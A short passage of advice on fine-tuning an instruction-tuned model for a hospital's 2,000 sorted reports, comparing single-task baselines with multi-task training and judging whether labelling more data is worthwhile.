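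With 2,000 sorted reports, the hospital should first fine-tune an instruction-tuned model on those reports alone and use the result as a baseline. Other tasks added only 0.6 points to the debate task with 1,000 examples, and training on an argumentation skill first did not improve Mistral's results on any of its five target tasks. Training on the reports and other tasks together still takes little effort to try, and the hospital should keep that model if it beats the baseline on held-out reports by more than the usual difference between two training runs. Sorting thousands more reports is unlikely to help much unless accuracy was still clearly rising between 1,000 and 2,000.
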